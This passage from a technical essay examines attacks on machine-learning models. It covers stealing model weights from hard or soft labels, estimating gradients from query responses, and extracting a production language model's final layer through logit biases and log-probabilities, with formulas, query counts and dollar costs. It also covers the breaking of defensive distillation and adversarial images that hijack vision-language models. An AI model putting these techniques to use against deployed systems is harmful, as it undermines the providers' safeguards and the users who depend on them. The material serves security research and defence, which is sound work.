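*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives a counterexample. The attackers copied a medical image classifier by showing it everyday photographs and a different type of medical image. The student did slightly better with hard labels than with soft ones. One table gives 36.32% against 34.69%, while the text gives 40.15% against 37.06%. The size of the gap is therefore unreliable, but hard labels lead in both. One plausible reason is that the classifier's probabilities on unfamiliar images were mostly error, and a student trained on soft labels copied that error in more detail.

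Labels alone can be enough to recover a network's weights. Earlier attacks needed exact logits, but *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) describes one that uses only labels and runs in a polynomial number of queries and polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes the polynomial claim for deep networks. If a neuron is almost always active, the attack can stall until an input switches it off, and finding such an input becomes exponentially harder with depth. These attacks are not a near-term threat to large language models, which take tokens rather than continuous inputs and have more complicated layers.

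A copy of the model also gives the attacker the gradients that the interface hides. Tramèr's group tested this on a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces through the interface would have taken about 800,000 queries. Copying the model first and then reconstructing the faces from the copy took 41,216 queries.

### Changing an input without gradients

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can estimate it from probabilities. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, added random noise u to an image x, subtracted the same noise, and compared the probabilities P of the label they wanted:

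gradient ≈ 1/(2nσ) × Σ ( P(x + σu) − P(x − σu) ) × u

Here σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of random directions. Directions count positively if they raise the probability and negatively if they lower it. The attackers tried to make Inception v3, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, give each photograph a randomly chosen wrong label. They could change each colour value by up to 5% of its range.

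| What the classifier returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

When the attackers could see only the top label's probability, they started from a picture of the class they wanted, so that its probability was visible from the beginning, and gradually changed the picture towards the original photograph. When they could see only labels, they added random noise to the image many times and measured how often the model still gave the chosen label. They used that share in place of the missing probability.

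An image-checking service at the time charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the three median attacks would cost about $28, $119 and $6,480.

All three attacks had a hard target, a single wrong label. The probabilities helped because they showed when a small change to the image moved the model's output towards that label. An attacker who sees only the label gets no visible response to most small changes, because the label changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary (*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, 2025). Soft outputs are therefore valuable to an attacker even when the attack doesn't use soft targets.

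Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries. *RoBIC* (2021) reports a drop from about a million queries per image to under a thousand, though for the easier task of finding any slightly altered image that fools the classifier. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), the best attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded 18% of the time within 100 queries and 67.5% within 5,000. An older method reached only 10% within 5,000. Access to probabilities still gives attackers a large advantage. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that some attacks that use probabilities need only dozens of queries, compared with thousands for attacks that use labels.

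Extra queries also give a defender more chances to notice the attack, because nearly all of them are slight variations of one image. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that caught one label-only attack after fewer than 40 queries on average. Withholding probabilities and monitoring traffic for similar images can therefore reinforce each other.

Services can instead return misleading probabilities. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a new random number for each query, which is the same as using a random temperature. The ranking stays the same, so accuracy does too, but small differences between queries become hard to interpret. Suppose a useful change to the image reduces the gap between two logits from 2 to 1.98. The top class's probability falls from .881 to .879. If the service happens to halve the original logits, the probability falls to .731 even though the image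 hasn't changed.

This improved robustness against a strong attack by up to 80%, but it doesn't protect against attacks that use only labels. An attacker can also average over repeated queries, so the defence makes the attack need more queries but doesn't make it impossible. An earlier defence altered the scores in a fixed, wave-like pattern to trap attackers in false minima. Dashtbani and colleagues got around it by reversing the direction of the search whenever it got stuck, which raised the attack's success rate by more than 35%.

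Estimating gradients for Prompt Matching would take many queries. Bailey and colleagues trained their images for up to 30,000 steps. If each estimate took, say, 100 queries, a 30,000-step run would take three million, even with one question per step. The interface would also have to return the full distribution at every position of a reply that the attacker supplies.

### Why providers restricted log-probabilities

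Zhao and Zhu observed in 2023 that developers of more powerful language models tended to reveal less about their models' probabilities. The following year, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues gave providers a specific reason for caution when they published an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They knew of no commercial interface that returned all the logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI allowed biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens.

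These two features together can reveal the whole distribution. Suppose the interface lists the top five tokens. An attacker adds the same large bias b to five tokens of their choice, which pushes them onto the list. For any two of them,

log qᵢ − log qⱼ = (zᵢ + b) − (zⱼ + b) = zᵢ − zⱼ

The bias and the sum in the softmax both cancel. The attacker includes the same reference token in every query and learns four new logits each time. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 25,000 queries for a single position.

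Carlini and colleagues used complete sets of logits to find the length of a model's final hidden vector. Each set is a fixed linear function of that vector, so if the vector has 2,048 numbers, at most 2,048 sets can be linearly independent. In a test on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the number of independent sets stopped growing at 2,048. From the same data, they could also recover the model's final layer up to a linear transformation.

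For less than $20, they extracted this layer from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The final layer is only a small part of a model, but developers had treated even its size as secret. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Nazir and colleagues recovered hidden prompts from probabilities, which is another reason to restrict access to probabilities.

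#### Rebuilding probabilities from text

Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't hide the distribution completely if the model still samples its replies, because an attacker can count how often each first token appears. Estimating a probability p with a typical relative error r takes about

n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

replies. An error of 10% takes 900 replies for a probability of 0.1, about 100,000 for 0.001 and about 100 million for one in a million. Sampling can therefore recover the likely outputs cheaply, but not the long tail of unlikely ones.

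If the service always returns the most likely token but still accepts biases, an attacker can raise one token's bias until that token becomes the output. The bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. By halving the range of possible values with each query, the attacker can locate a gap between 0 and 100 to within 0.01 in 14 queries. Carlini and colleagues also developed an attack for interfaces that accept biases but return no log-probabilities.

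Someone copying a model rarely needs to rebuild its distributions, since training on sampled text has the same expected gradient as training on the soft targets. Sampling is a much worse substitute for someone optimising an input, who has to detect how a small change to the input affects the output. If the change raises a probability from .100 to .101, the optimiser needs about 180,000 replies to each version of the input to make the sampling error as small as the difference. If the interface returned precise probabilities, two queries would be enough. Gradient estimates can tolerate some noise, so an attack based on sampling wouldn't need this precision at every step, but it would still need far more queries in total.

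### Defensive distillation and its failure

Soft targets have also served as a defence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier at a high temperature, then trained a second network of the same size on the classifier's soft outputs at the same temperature. They ran this second network at a temperature of 1. On one network, this "defensive distillation" cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% and reduced the gradients used in the attack by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against another existing attack.

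The same month, Carlini and Wagner found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that the protection came mainly from the size of the logits. During training at T = 100, the network divides its logits by 100 before the softmax, so it has to learn logits about 100 times as large to be equally confident. After training, the logits are no longer divided, so the softmax receives them at full size. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in the distilled one.

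Logits this large make the computed gradient zero. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the logits gives the less likely class a probability of about 0.00005. A gap of 1,000 gives it about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The network's distribution is then identical to a hard target on the correct label, so q − p is zero and an attacker can't use the gradient to find changes that increase the loss on that label.

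A hard target on a wrong label should still work, because q − p is about −1 for that label's logit. But software that computes the probability and then takes its logarithm loses the information to rounding. A better calculation can recover the information because it is still in the network.

Carlini and Wagner took an attack that had succeeded only 0.45% of the time, divided the logits by the temperature T before the softmax, and made two other small changes. The modified attack made the distilled network give a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of handwritten digits by changing about 36 pixels in each. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. Because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, the higher rate doesn't mean that distillation made the network weaker, but there was no sign that distillation made it safer.

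Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), applies a stronger attack that compares the logits directly and so avoids the softmax. It succeeded every time against networks distilled at T = 100, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation did increase the average change the attack needed, measured in the ℓ2 norm, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of 0.60 is only about 3 levels out of 255 per colour value.

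In the original experiments on MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. With the stronger attack, temperature barely correlated with the size of the change needed to fool the network (−0.05). An attacker didn't need the distilled network's gradients, because images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence nearly always fooled the distilled one too. A simple one-step attack still failed after the logits had been divided by T, and this remained unexplained.

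A defence can thus look strong because the attack used to test it has a poor objective. Carlini and Wagner advised designers to find out why an attack fails before concluding that the defence works. The problem extended beyond distillation. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Athalye and colleagues that hidden or distorted gradients were common in defences and left them open to new attacks. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark, applies a similar test to language models. It trains copies on a model's protected replies, both as they are and after the attacker has rewritten them.

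*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant. Soft targets have since been more useful when combined with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. In *LTD*, Chen and Lee (2021) argued that hard labels are inaccurate for ambiguous pictures and replaced them with soft labels from a teacher at a fairly low temperature. They used different, fixed temperatures for the teacher and student, which avoided vanishing gradients.

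On CIFAR-10, their network classified 55.09% of images correctly under attack, or 58.19% when they added a method that also perturbs the weights during training. On ImageNet it reached 42.08%, about four percentage points better than earlier results with the same type of network. These gains are modest but more credible than those of defensive distillation, because the networks learned to resist attacks with working gradients. The results are for image classifiers, so they don't show that soft labels would protect a vision-language model.

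### Noise, compression and unfamiliar models

Bailey and colleagues tested two simple defences for vision-language models, adding random noise to an image and compressing it as a JPEG. They tested these only on images that make LLaVA write a fixed sentence. Images trained with larger perturbation budgets withstood more noise. The most robust images contained a square patch of trained pixels that worked anywhere in the picture. These patches had to cover about half the picture to reach a 98% success rate, and recognisable objects and text emerged in them during training. Such large features survive noise and compression better than fine patterns.

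These results may not apply to Prompt Matching. Imitating a prompt depends on subtler changes to the output, which could make the images more fragile. But the prompt-matching images that worked well also had very large budgets, and large budgets helped fixed-sentence images resist noise. Neither test covers an attacker who expects the defence and includes noise or compression in the training, so even a high rate of blocked images would have been weak evidence of security.

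A bigger obstacle was that the images worked only on the models they were trained on. Fixed-sentence images never transferred between LLaVA and BLIP-2 in either direction. When Bailey and colleagues trained one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together, it succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but 0% on BLIP-2. In informal tests, prompt-matching images also failed on models they weren't trained on.

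An experiment with two training models and one unfamiliar model is too small to show that such images can't transfer. Yang and colleagues' images often worked on unfamiliar models, although they were made for a different goal. Partial transfer can also be useful. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), the best probability-based and label-based attacks on image classifiers both use a surrogate, a model whose gradients the attacker can compute, to guide their queries to the real target.

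The image trained on two models reduced the loss on BLIP-2 from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is the average per token in natural logarithms, the typical probability of each correct token rose from 0.7% to between 2% and 5%, which is still far too low to produce the whole sentence. An attacker with access to BLIP-2's probabilities could have used this improvement to keep adjusting the image, while one who saw only its text would have seen a success rate of 0% throughout.
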